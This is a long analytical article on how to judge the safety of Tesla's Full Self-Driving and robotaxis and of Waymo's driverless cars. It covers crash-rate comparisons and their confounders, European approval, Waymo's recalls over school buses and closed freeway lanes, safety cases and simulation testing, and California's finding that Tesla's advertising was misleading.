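Tesla answers most of these objections by saying that its main comparison is with manually driven Teslas, which belong to the same fleet and report crashes in the same way, and that the national average is only supporting evidence. Teslarati gives the February 2026 figures as 5,300,676 miles per major collision on FSD and 2,175,763 in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, which means 59 percent fewer collisions per mile on FSD.

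Tesla is right that this is the better comparison. Both groups have the same kind of airbags, some crashes in both go unrecorded because the transmitter fails, and the cars are much closer in age. With 830 collisions in the FSD group, chance can't explain the difference. Road type explains a little of it. If collisions are three times as common off the highway, the extra highway miles alone would make FSD look about 20 percent better, and removing that effect would lower the ratio from 2.4 to about 2.

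Tesla made a version of this adjustment for European regulators by comparing the groups on each type of road. FSD had 45 percent fewer major collisions on highways, 69 percent fewer on arterial roads, 50 percent fewer on urban collector streets and 40 percent fewer on local streets.

Drivers still choose when to use FSD. Tesla admits in the same document that it didn't control for weather, time of day, traffic or driving difficulty, and that its results shouldn't be read "as causal estimates". Reuters notes that drivers often avoid driver assistance in complicated traffic, where it feels unsafe to them. Koopman adds that FSD reportedly switches off in sun glare, so the human has to drive in some of the worst conditions.

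If local streets had 1 collision per million miles in easy conditions and 4 in hard ones, whether FSD or a person was driving, a difference in conditions alone could make FSD look safer. With 95 percent of FSD miles and 70 percent of manual miles in easy conditions, FSD would have 1.15 collisions per million miles and manual driving 1.9. FSD's rate would be 39 percent lower, almost exactly the reduction Tesla reports on local streets, even though FSD prevented no collisions. Driving conditions are a much less likely explanation for the 69 percent reduction on arterial roads. At the same assumed collision rates, nearly three-quarters of manual miles there would have to be in hard conditions, even if no FSD miles were.

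The groups differ in other ways too. In Tesla's European analysis, the FSD group includes only cars with Tesla's newest computer, while the manually driven group includes older models. People who pay for FSD may also be older, richer or more careful than other owners. If a driver switches FSD off and crashes six seconds later, Tesla doesn't count the crash under FSD and presumably counts it under manual driving.

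The engineer Noah Goodall examined similar problems with Autopilot crash data years earlier in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*. Adjusting for freeway driving cut Autopilot's advantage from 43 percent to 10 percent. Goodall also estimated that adjusting for drivers' ages would raise Tesla's reported crash rates by 11 percent in a comparison with the general public, because young drivers crash most and few of them own Teslas.

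Adjusting for road type reduces FSD's advantage much less than it reduced Autopilot's, which counts in Tesla's favor. But The Verge Today quotes Goodall as saying of the new report, "I put very little faith in these numbers," and citing Tesla's "past deceptions."

Tesla's figures for its own fleet have also changed without explanation. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 993,000 miles in Teslas that weren't using Autopilot. A few months later, it reported one per 2.18 million miles in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Cars without those features account for less than 1 percent of manual miles, so excluding them can't have doubled the distance between crashes. Tesla must have changed what it counts, and the change reduced the ratio of miles per crash with its driving software to miles per crash without it from 6.4 to 2.4.

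Tesla could settle much of this with data it already has. It periodically gives owners free trials of FSD. If it offered a trial to a randomly chosen half of its eligible owners, it could compare all crashes in the two halves, including those with FSD off. Neither the drivers' choice of when to use the software nor the five-second window would then distort the result. Fewer crashes among the owners offered a trial would be good evidence that FSD prevents crashes.

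Until Tesla publishes something of the kind, it can support only the claim that major collisions are less common when owners have FSD on than when they drive similar cars themselves. The software and the driver supervising it may well account for part of the difference. Koopman argues that a fair comparison could even find that driving with FSD on is more dangerous than driving with it off. The large gap on arterial roads makes that less likely, at least on those roads, but we can't rule it out from Tesla's totals.

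### Deaths, and reports nobody can read

Tesla's safety report gives no figure for deaths, so journalists have tried to count them. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that Tesla accounts for about 85 percent of the driver-assistance crash reports that NHTSA receives, covering nearly 4,000 crashes. Tesla has the written account withheld as confidential business information in 99.9 percent of its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. Lambert matches the remaining details, such as the city, the time and the car's speed, with local news about fatal accidents.

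*Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) uses this method to identify four fatal crashes among the 236 crashes that Tesla reported for July 2026. The public had not connected any of the four to Autopilot or FSD. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes another three. The reports show that the software was on around the time of each crash, but not whether it caused the crash.

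A record number of crashes doesn't show a worse rate either. In February, Teslarati expected customers to drive about 10 billion miles on FSD in 2026, or more than 800 million a month. At the average American rate, there would be about ten deaths in a month's driving. Four fatal crashes is fewer, even without counting the extra miles on Autopilot. But the national figure includes motorcycles and old cars, FSD drives mostly on highways, and Tesla may not learn of every death, so these numbers can't show whether FSD is more or less deadly than ordinary driving.

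Motorhead's claim that FSD is getting worse calls for the same caution. Airbag crashes in Teslas using driver assistance rose about 2.7-fold from the first nine months of 2025 to the same months of 2026. If Teslarati's forecast was right, FSD miles grew about 2.4-fold over the year. The share of miles driven off the highway also rose, from 36 to 42 percent between Tesla's November 2025 and October 2026 reports, and that alone would add some crashes. Most of the increase seems to come from more driving and a larger share of it off the highway.

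### How European regulators received the figures

In Europe, Tesla needed officials to accept its evidence before it could sell FSD. The software breaks several EU rules for driver assistance, including limits on speed and on when the car may change lanes without the driver prompting it. Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law lets one country exempt new technology from such rules if the technology is at least as safe. Other countries can then recognise the exemption, or the member states can vote to extend it to the whole Union.

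The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, did not rely only on Tesla's crash ratios when it granted the exemption on April 10, 2026. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that RDW reviewed data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving and carried out more than 1,000 test runs. RDW later said that Dutch customers had driven 24 million kilometres "without relevant incidents".

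Tesla's European tests were less conclusive than they sound. Its engineers drove 793,000 miles with no collision "due to" FSD's performance. At the rate Tesla gives for European owners driving themselves, those owners would have had about 0.6 collisions over that distance, so more likely than not they would have had none either. FSD also passed 98.9 percent of 6,974 roundabout tests with no safety-critical event. At that rate, a driver who meets five roundabouts a day would see it fail at one about every 18 days, which is why somebody has to supervise it.

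By late August, Tesla had data from about 70,000 customers in five countries. Teslas using FSD had been in 12 collisions over 102.1 million kilometres, while manually driven Teslas with active safety features had been in 627 collisions over 1,295.7 million kilometres. Tesla presented this as 4.1 times fewer crashes with FSD.

| Roads | FSD | Manually driven Teslas | FSD collisions expected at the manual rate |
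|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 3 collisions in 65.5 million km | 137 in 578.1 million km | 15.5 |
| Other roads | 9 collisions in 36.6 million km | 490 in 717.6 million km | 25.0 |

On the same mix of roads, manual drivers would have had about 40 collisions, 3.4 times as many as FSD. FSD's twelve collisions are a small count, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 6.5. In July, Tesla had reported a higher ratio, 5.2 over 65 million kilometres, which implies about six FSD collisions. About six more occurred over the next 37 million kilometres. Chance could easily explain the drop in the ratio, which shows how unreliable the earlier figure was. The comparison also has the same weakness as the American one, because European owners decide when to switch FSD on.

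Several governments objected to how the software drives, particularly its speeding. Tesla had asked for permission for FSD to exceed the speed limit when surrounding traffic did. It supported the request with 708 samples of European driving in which FSD was over the detected limit, and reported that in 98 percent of high-speed cases the car was no faster than the median vehicle around it. Alvarez calls this "speed compliance", although FSD was speeding in every sample. France rejected the system in July, and Sweden also withheld support.

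Tesla agreed in September to limit speeding by the software to 10 percent above the speed limit, according to *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026). A Belgian campaign group, Johanna.be, then documented speeds as much as 50 percent above the limit. Germany raised similar concerns and called the name "Full Self-Driving" misleading. In October its transport minister backed fast approval as Tesla offered to change the name, according to *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026). In Europe the product is now called Tesla Assisted Driving.

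The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group in Brussels, also objected to the procedure. In April, it complained in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that a committee, meeting in private, could allow hands-off driving in cities across Europe based on one national approval.

The committee has taken longer than Tesla hoped. *Tesla repousse encore l'arrivée de son FSD dans l'Union européenne* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the committee discussed the subject for 25 minutes in October but did not vote. A vote planned for December 1 has moved to December 15, and ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) says only that a decision is possible on that date. Italy became the twelfth country to accept the system in November. EU-wide approval requires 15 countries that together have 65 percent of the Union's population, and the twelve have less than a third. Three more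 votes would be enough only if they came from large countries such as Germany, Spain and Poland.

### Fourteen crashes in Austin

It is easier to tell who was driving in Tesla's robotaxis, though the first ones carried safety monitors. Tesla reported 14 crashes between the start of the Austin service in June 2025 and February 2026. Electrek estimated that the fleet had driven roughly 800,000 miles, which works out to one crash per 57,000 miles. Because 14 crashes is a small sample, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000.

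Electrek and Fortune both reported that this was about four times the human rate, and Fortune attributed the comparison to Tesla's published findings. A ratio of four implies that people crash once in about 229,000 miles, which is Tesla's estimate for minor collisions by average drivers. The journalists were therefore using Tesla's benchmark, which is flawed even when the result is bad for Tesla.

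The robotaxi reports also include much lighter contact than Tesla's estimate for minor collisions, which starts from impacts strong enough for a car's crash sensors to register. Fortune describes two cases of a robotaxi reversing into a fixed object at 1 or 2 miles per hour, a collision with a truck at 4 miles per hour, and a collision with a bus while the Tesla was stationary. In the most worrying case, a robotaxi drove straight into a fixed object at 17 miles per hour.

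Other benchmarks produce very different results. IIHS judged that a person would have reported 22 percent of robotaxi crashes to the police. At that rate, about 3 of Tesla's 14 crashes would have been reported.

| Human benchmark | Human crashes per million miles | Tesla's crashes per million miles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's estimate for minor collisions | 4.4 | 17.5 (all 14) | Four times as many |
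| Police-reported crashes in Austin, from the IIHS study | 3.4 | 3.9 (about 3 crashes) | About the same |
| Crashes with any damage in San Francisco, estimated from cars with cameras | 17.6 | 17.5 (all 14) | The same |

None of these results is reliable enough to quote. Driving in Austin differs from driving in San Francisco, three crashes is a very small sample, and IIHS's 22 percent came from other companies' cars. The mileage is also an estimate. If the true figure was 600,000, the robotaxis crashed once in 43,000 miles, and if it was a million, once in 71,000. The early record doesn't show that Tesla's robotaxis were four times worse than human drivers, and it doesn't show that they were safer either, especially since a monitor in each car could step in before a crash.

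### Robotaxis without monitors

Tesla began removing the monitors on January 22, 2026. By the end of September, its robotaxis had been in 43 reported crashes, according to Motorhead, 19 with a monitor on board and 24 without. The cars without monitors had driven nearly 2 million miles, or one crash per 83,000 miles, with an uncertainty range of about 56,000 to 130,000. This crash rate is no worse than the early rate with monitors, and may be better.

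If Tesla's mileage is right, its driverless crash rate fell slightly between May and September, by an amount that could be chance. Tesla announced its 380,000th driverless mile in July, so the six crashes in May and June happened over at most that distance, or at least one per 63,000 miles. The 18 crashes from July to September happened over roughly 1.6 million miles, or about one per 90,000. Motorhead argues that the record is deteriorating because driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but those counts don't adjust for the fleet driving much more.

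Tesla's best argument is its low number of injury crashes. Motorhead mentions one driverless crash with an injury. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes a 5 mph crash in Austin that also led to a hospital visit, though somebody may have been supervising that car. At the rate Waymo uses for human drivers in Austin, people would have had six or seven injury crashes over 2 million miles, with only a 4 percent chance of two or fewer. This result is promising, but it depends heavily on the mileage, which Tesla announces without the detail needed to check it. If the true distance were half as long, average drivers would have a 37 percent chance of doing as well.

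Tesla used to withhold the written accounts of its robotaxi crashes, as it still does for customers' cars, but recent ones are public. Without these accounts, a crash's injury label can mislead. For example, NHTSA's data list a September crash in Dallas as a minor injury with hospitalization. According to the account in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, the car drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour near a work zone, and a passenger later said they had sought medical care.

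The accounts also describe the five crashes in which a remote operator had control. According to Motorhead, three of them happened after Tesla began removing monitors. In at least four, the robotaxi had stopped or couldn't continue by itself. Tesla reported to NHTSA that its software was "verified engaged" in all five, and for two it didn't list a remote operator in the driver field. None of the more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox describes a crash of this kind.

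Every remote takeover in the reports ended in a collision, as Loynds writes, because the reports cover only crashes. Nobody outside Tesla knows how many takeovers ended safely. These five crashes should count toward the service's crash rate, since passengers are exposed to the remote driver's mistakes as well as the software's. The crashes are good evidence that the software sometimes gets stuck, but we can learn little else from them about how well it drives.

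On September 3, 2026, Tesla began offering rides in Austin in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. By mid-November, Cybercabs had been in eight reported crashes. Four involved driverless cars in Austin, and the other four involved versions with manual controls and a human supervisor, in Austin, Lehi, Philadelphia and Tampa. Most happened at very low speed, including contact with an SUV at 0.4 miles per hour. One happened at 53 miles per hour, and Tesla listed injuries from that crash as unknown.

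NHTSA opened an audit on the day the Cybercab service began. Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, some of which assume a car has a brake pedal and mirrors. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the agency will examine the data behind Tesla's certification, including any decision that some standards don't apply to the Cybercab. The audit covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles.

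## Dangerous behaviour that crash rates miss

A robotaxi that illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone does not raise its company's crash rate. Waymo's crash rate is far below the human benchmark, yet between December 2025 and November 2026 the company filed five recalls over how its cars drove. A recall is a notice to NHTSA that vehicles already on the road have a safety defect, which the company then has to fix.

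| Filed | What the cars did | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Passed stopped school buses | 3,067 | New software, installed in November 2025 |
| May 2026 | Slowed but didn't stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when the cars drive, with a final fix to follow |
| June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | 3,871 | New software, installed in June |
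| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving while Waymo works on a fix |
| November 2026 | Failed to stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | New software, installed by November 6 |

The November vehicle count comes from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* gives 3,871, the same number as in June.

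### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and extending its stop arm, because children may be about to cross. On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street and stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front and down its other side. It passed near students who were getting off, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), with which the agency opened its first investigation. NHTSA thought there had probably been similar incidents already, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

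Waymo traced the problem to a software release dated August 20. Its cars were already programmed to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, so some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were blocking it and drove on. Waymo's recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Waymo finished installing a fix on November 17, eight weeks after the first incident it knew of.

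Waymo's cars kept passing school buses. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers also passed the bus, and there was no crash. Correcting the software's priorities could not have prevented this incident, because the car had stopped properly and the assistant made the mistake.

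The Austin school district documented 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles, and schools in Atlanta recorded six more, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one of the Austin cases, a car moved off while a student was crossing. Government Technology quoted a complaint that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended".

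On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 vehicles to determine whether a recall had fixed the defect. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that "a majority" of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after November 17, 2025. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. NHTSA has not found that the fix failed, and it is keeping the total number of incidents confidential.

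Most of the incidents came after the fix, but the rate per mile could still have fallen sharply. At two million miles a week, Waymo drove about 18 million miles between the faulty release's wide deployment in mid-September and the completion of the fix. It drove more than 100 million in the following seven months. If incidents had split evenly between the two periods, the rate per mile would have fallen by more than 80 percent. Without the incident count, nobody outside Waymo and the government can calculate the actual change. Even a large improvement might not satisfy NHTSA, because the recall was supposed to make the cars stay stopped.

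### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. On April 11, 2026, one of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix, and on April 19 five more did the same. On May 18, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, told reporters that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged, according to The Washington Times (2026).

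Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day and later decided on a recall. It said in its recall notice (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026) that the software had failed to recognise the construction zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The new software was meant to recognise such zones better and slow down inside them. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that had entered one. The company began returning to freeways on June 25.

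The fix did not prevent further incidents in closed lanes. Rivers reports eight more between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. The California DMV described three Waymos entering a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. On Highway 280, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic. Rivers says it drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

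The California DMV ordered Waymo's driverless cars off freeways from November 11, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). To return, Waymo will have to show that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complicated road conditions. Waymo pointed out that there had been no collision or injuries near Burlingame.

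The order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On November 19, Waymo filed a recall because its cars had entered closed freeway lanes. It said they did so in unusual circumstances and had caused no collisions or injuries. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) says the company was still working on the remedy.

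### Floods, police and fire crews

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo acknowledged that driving into such water can cause a loss of control. Also on April 20, the company stopped its cars from driving at times and in places where flooding on higher-speed roads was more likely. NHTSA's reply classed this restriction as an interim remedy and told Waymo to file an amended report once it had a final remedy.

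The car's sensors worked in the flood, as they generally did around school buses, but the software made a bad decision about the hazard it had detected. Waymo gave a similar explanation for some of the freeway incidents, saying that the software put avoiding another hazard ahead of staying out of the construction zone. Better cameras would not fix this kind of fault. It can also appear suddenly when engineers change a different part of the software, as happened in August 2025.

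The second November recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic by hand. The Waymo had followed the officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Claims Journal mentions no injuries.

Crash data are especially uninformative about cars that obstruct ambulances or fire engines. In 2023 San Francisco's fire department complained that robotaxis had interfered with its crews dozens of times. If a stalled car delays an ambulance by two minutes, a patient may die without any collision, and NHTSA's Standing General Order only requires companies to report crashes. Waymo's cars could also have blocked emergency vehicles when they froze during San Francisco's power cut. California's new immobilization reports should show how often driverless cars get stuck, but not how much harm the delays cause.

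### The child in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during school drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo told NHTSA about the crash that day and reported minor injuries. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) says investigators will examine whether the car was cautious enough given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. They will also look at its speed and what it did after the impact. The NTSB has opened its own investigation.

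This case appears in the crash data as one crash with a minor injury, but the crash rate doesn't show whether a more careful driver would have avoided it. That depends largely on how fast the car was going before the child came into view.

Suppose a child appears 20 feet ahead of a car that starts to brake after 0.2 seconds and decelerates at 0.8 times the strength of gravity. If the car is traveling at 15 miles per hour, it stops with about 6 feet to spare. At 25 miles per hour, it hits the child at about 18 miles per hour. A human driver who takes a full second to react would hit the child at full speed in both cases. A robotaxi could therefore react much faster than a person and still be driving too fast for a street full of children.

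### Why events without crashes matter

None of the freeway incidents Waymo reported in November led to a collision. This is reassuring only if a car can enter a closed lane many times with little risk of hitting someone, and a few dozen incidents are too few to show that.

None of the 25 school bus violations recorded in Austin and Atlanta led to a collision, but 25 is too few to show that the risk is low. By the rule of three, the risk of hitting someone could be as high as about 12 percent per illegal pass. If the risk were 1 in 100, there would be a 78 percent chance of no collision in 25 passes, but a fleet that kept passing buses illegally would hit someone about once every hundred times.

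Software faults also tend to affect many cars at once. Waymo's cars run much the same program, so if one handles a situation badly, all of them may, whereas one human driver's mistake doesn't make drivers in other cities more likely to repeat it. The 13 construction-zone incidents in April and May happened on only three days. The usual way of calculating confidence intervals assumes that crashes happen independently, so it understates the uncertainty when they cluster. If a certain kind of crash always came in groups of seven, the margin of error on its rate would be about 2.6 times as wide as the standard formula gives.

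Two imaginary fleets each average ten serious crashes a year. In the first, the crashes happen independently. The second normally has none, but each year there is a one-in-ten chance that a bad software release causes 100. Although the second fleet is just as dangerous on average, there is a 73 percent chance that its serious crash rate will still be zero after three years.

In practice, a company would probably take its cars off the road long before the hundredth crash. Waymo imposed restrictions within a day of the May freeway incidents and on the same day as the flood. But a quick response can't help if many cars meet the hazard within hours. The company also has to notice the fault before it can respond, and Waymo took eight weeks to identify the school bus problem and finish the repair.

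Waymo's published safety comparison leaves out some of these dangers because it covers only surface streets. If one of the cars on Highway 101 had driven into a road crew, Waymo's advertised figure of "95 percent fewer" serious crashes would not have changed.

### The case for counting total harm

Waymo's defenders can fairly say that "recall" makes these problems sound worse than they are. An ordinary carmaker has to write to owners and persuade them to visit a dealer, and some owners never go. Waymo owns its cars and can update all of them within days. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* describes the flood recall as an earlier software fix. A company that files a recall for every fault it finds may also be safer than one that files none, and Waymo calls the November recalls standard steps in its approach to safety.

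Human drivers also make all these mistakes. Waymo's Safety Board, the internal group that decides on recalls, considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before it decided to file the recall. The January incident in Austin involved five such drivers. A fair comparison would need the number of stopped buses that Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered, and Waymo's notice gives neither number.

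The strongest argument for judging Waymo by total harm is that keeping its cars off the road would also hurt people. In the second quarter of 2026, Waymo drove nearly 4 million miles a week. At its published rates, it had about 12 fewer injury crashes a week than human drivers would have over the same distance. Even if people would have driven only the half of those miles that carried a passenger, Waymo still had about five fewer a week. Shutting down the whole service over how its cars behave around school buses might well cause more injuries than it prevented.

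However, regulators can demand that Waymo fix a fault, or keep its cars away from conditions they can't handle, so they haven't had to choose between a faulty Waymo and an average human driver. California's order did the latter and left the service running on surface streets, where the evidence for it is good. Waymo has no published record of fewer crashes on freeways to weigh against the danger to road workers.

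Total harm is the right measure, but it has to include likely future harm as well as past harm. The school bus and freeway incidents are evidence of risks that Waymo's crash rate barely reflects, although they don't negate its reduction in injury crashes. The freeway incidents after the June fix suggest that at least one of those risks was harder to remove than Waymo had thought.

### Safety cases and release criteria

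Engineers in aviation, railways and nuclear power have long had to judge whether a system is safe before it has had enough accidents to measure its safety. They often write a safety case, an argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use. They split this broad claim into narrower ones and give evidence for each.

For example, a robotaxi company might claim that its cars don't endanger children getting off school buses. That claim depends on at least four narrower ones: the cars recognise a stopped bus, they stay stopped until its signals are off, remote assistants answer questions about it correctly, and new software doesn't undo any of this. The August 2025 release showed that the second and fourth claims were false, and the remote assistant's mistake in January was evidence against the third. When a company has written such claims down in a safety case, an incident without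 a crash can be useful evidence because it can contradict one of them.

UL 4600 is a standard for assessing an automated vehicle's safety case, which is the argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. An assessor checks whether the argument covers the hazards it should and whether the evidence supports it. The standard doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a driving test. The assessment can expose a missing step, but a well-organised argument may still depend on a wrong assumption or leave out a hazard that nobody thought of.

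In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Liu, Yan and colleagues criticise UL 4600 and similar standards for focusing on the vehicle's own functions, such as sensors and perception, and neglecting how it behaves in traffic. This seems a little harsh on UL 4600, since a safety case can include claims about traffic behaviour or remote staff. But they are right that a document can't replace observing how the car drives.

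Waymo has published the types of criteria it uses to decide whether new software is ready, including predicted crash risk and compliance with traffic rules. The criteria show that the company doesn't rely on its past crash rate alone, but outsiders can't check a particular release without the pass marks and the results. Liu and colleagues say that companies disclose little about their internal tests and that the details are often inaccessible.

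Waymo's recall notices show that the August 2025 release went out to the fleet with the school bus fault, so either the company's tests didn't include the right situation or Waymo didn't consider the behaviour serious enough to stop the release. The notices also show that a Field Safety Committee can restrict where the cars drive before the Safety Board decides on a recall. This arrangement is sensible, but outsiders usually learn about the committee's decisions only when Waymo has to report a defect.

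### Audits and driving tests

An outside auditor can examine documents that a company won't publish. Waymo cites an audit of this kind in support of its remote assistance. An audit can establish that staff receive training, that the company follows its own procedures and that it investigates mistakes, but not that an assistant will answer correctly about a particular bus. The company usually pays the auditor and decides how much of the report to release, so the public may see only a certificate or a summary.

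Government investigators are in a stronger position because they can demand records that a company doesn't want to provide, but they don't always share what they learn. For example, NHTSA has not published its count of school bus incidents.

A third-party driving test can produce public evidence. Researchers at the University of Michigan have designed one with two parts. The first resembles a human driving test and checks basic skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in or a pedestrian who steps into the road. The second runs the software in simulated city traffic to estimate its crash rate and find failures that nobody thought to test for.

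Simulating ordinary traffic would be slow, since most miles are uneventful. The Michigan team therefore makes other road users do dangerous things more often than they really would, then corrects for it. If a dangerous event happens with frequency p in real traffic and q in the simulation, each resulting crash counts as p ÷ q of a crash:

estimated crash rate = sum of (p ÷ q) for every simulated crash ÷ simulated miles

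Suppose a certain dangerous cut-in happens once every 10,000 miles in real traffic and once every 10 miles in the simulation. Each crash it causes in the simulation then counts as a thousandth of a crash. Twenty such crashes in 10,000 simulated miles give an estimate of 2 crashes per million miles in real traffic. If the simulation had used the real frequency of cut-ins, it would have needed about 10 million miles to produce the same twenty crashes.

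The team's latest paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), tested Autoware.Universe, free driving software that many researchers use. The software passed the tests for 6 of 14 basic skills. It never hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk in 50 test cases, but it had a collision in 79 percent of the cases in which someone crossed elsewhere. In the traffic simulation, it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times as often as an average human driver. The simulation also showed that the software got stuck at certain roundabouts, a problem its developers then fixed.

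The researchers run each case three times, and the software fails a skill if any run ends in a collision. Autoware failed at left turns across oncoming traffic, although fewer than 3 percent of those cases ended in a collision. Some cases also require harder braking than was used in 99 percent of the human responses in the team's data, so a decent human driver might fail a few too. The pass count is therefore better for finding weaknesses than for comparing software with people.

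The simulated crash rate is more directly comparable, provided the simulation is realistic. The team checked this by simulating human drivers, who crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's real crash data. This is good evidence that the simulation produces about the right number of crashes between human drivers, but it doesn't prove that simulated drivers would react realistically to a robotaxi that behaves in ways no human does.

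The tests would probably have missed most of Waymo's recent problems. They covered only city streets with a 30 mph limit, in daylight and good weather, so they excluded freeways and floods. The researchers chose skills related to common types of crash, which leaves out passing a school bus without hitting anyone. They say more scenarios can be added to the method, and an obvious one would be a pedestrian running out from behind a parked SUV, tested at several speeds.

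The results also provide very little evidence about commercial robotaxis. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Autoware may not perform as well as systems like Waymo's. On a test track, they tested a Tesla running an old version of Full Self-Driving on two of the 14 skills, mainly to show that the method works with real cars, and it passed both. They did not test a Waymo, and no federal rule requires the company to submit one.

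## When regulators and courts judge a claim misleading

In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) found that Tesla had misled customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". A year earlier, Cruise had admitted giving federal officials a false report about a crash. Investors and car buyers who sued Tesla have had less success, largely because they have to prove more. No regulator or court in these cases decided whether a figure such as "seven times safer" is right.

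| Who brings the case | What they have to show |
|---|---|
| A regulator protecting consumers | The claim would probably mislead a reasonable customer |
| A safety regulator | The company left out or misstated something it had to report |
| Buyers suing as a group | The claim was misleading, and all of them saw it |
| Investors | The statement was false or misleading when the company made it, and the company meant to deceive or was extremely reckless |
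| People hurt in a crash | A defect or an inadequate warning helped to cause the injury |

### "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" in California

The California DMV licenses companies to make and sell cars in the state, so it can threaten a carmaker's business there. It began investigating Tesla's advertising in May 2021. *Tesla Falsely Advertises Autopilot, Full Self-Driving Tech* (Stumpf, 2022) reports that the DMV objected to four things on Tesla's website. Two were the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The other two were sentences under the "Full Self-Driving Capability" heading, which said that the system was designed to make short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat" and that all drivers had to do was get in and tell the car where to go.

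The California DMV's case against Tesla began in July 2022, although sources disagree about the date. The original complaints are dated July 28, 2022, according to KSL's *California regulator claims Tesla falsely advertised Autopilot, Full Self-Driving*. The DMV's 2025 press release, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, dates the accusations to November 2023. That is probably the date of a revised version, since Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot* gives the case's formal title as "In the Matter of the First Amended Accusation".

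Tesla replied that it had repeatedly told customers to supervise the car. It also argued that "capability" meant the cars would be able to drive themselves after future software updates, Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) reported. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023), the company added that the DMV had given the names "implicit approval" by not objecting to them, and that the right to free speech protects truthful advertising.

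The argument about approval has some merit, because Tesla had been selling Full Self-Driving since 2016. But it concerns whether a penalty would be fair, and customers could have misunderstood the name no matter how long the DMV had tolerated it. The free speech argument depends on whether Tesla's advertising was misleading, because free speech law doesn't protect misleading advertising.

In a 2020 interview, Musk called criticism of the name "Autopilot" idiotic, arguing that new owners don't instantly trust a car to drive itself because of what it's called. He may well be right that drivers come to trust the software mostly by using it. But people reading Tesla's website are deciding whether to buy, and they can't learn from experience until they have paid.

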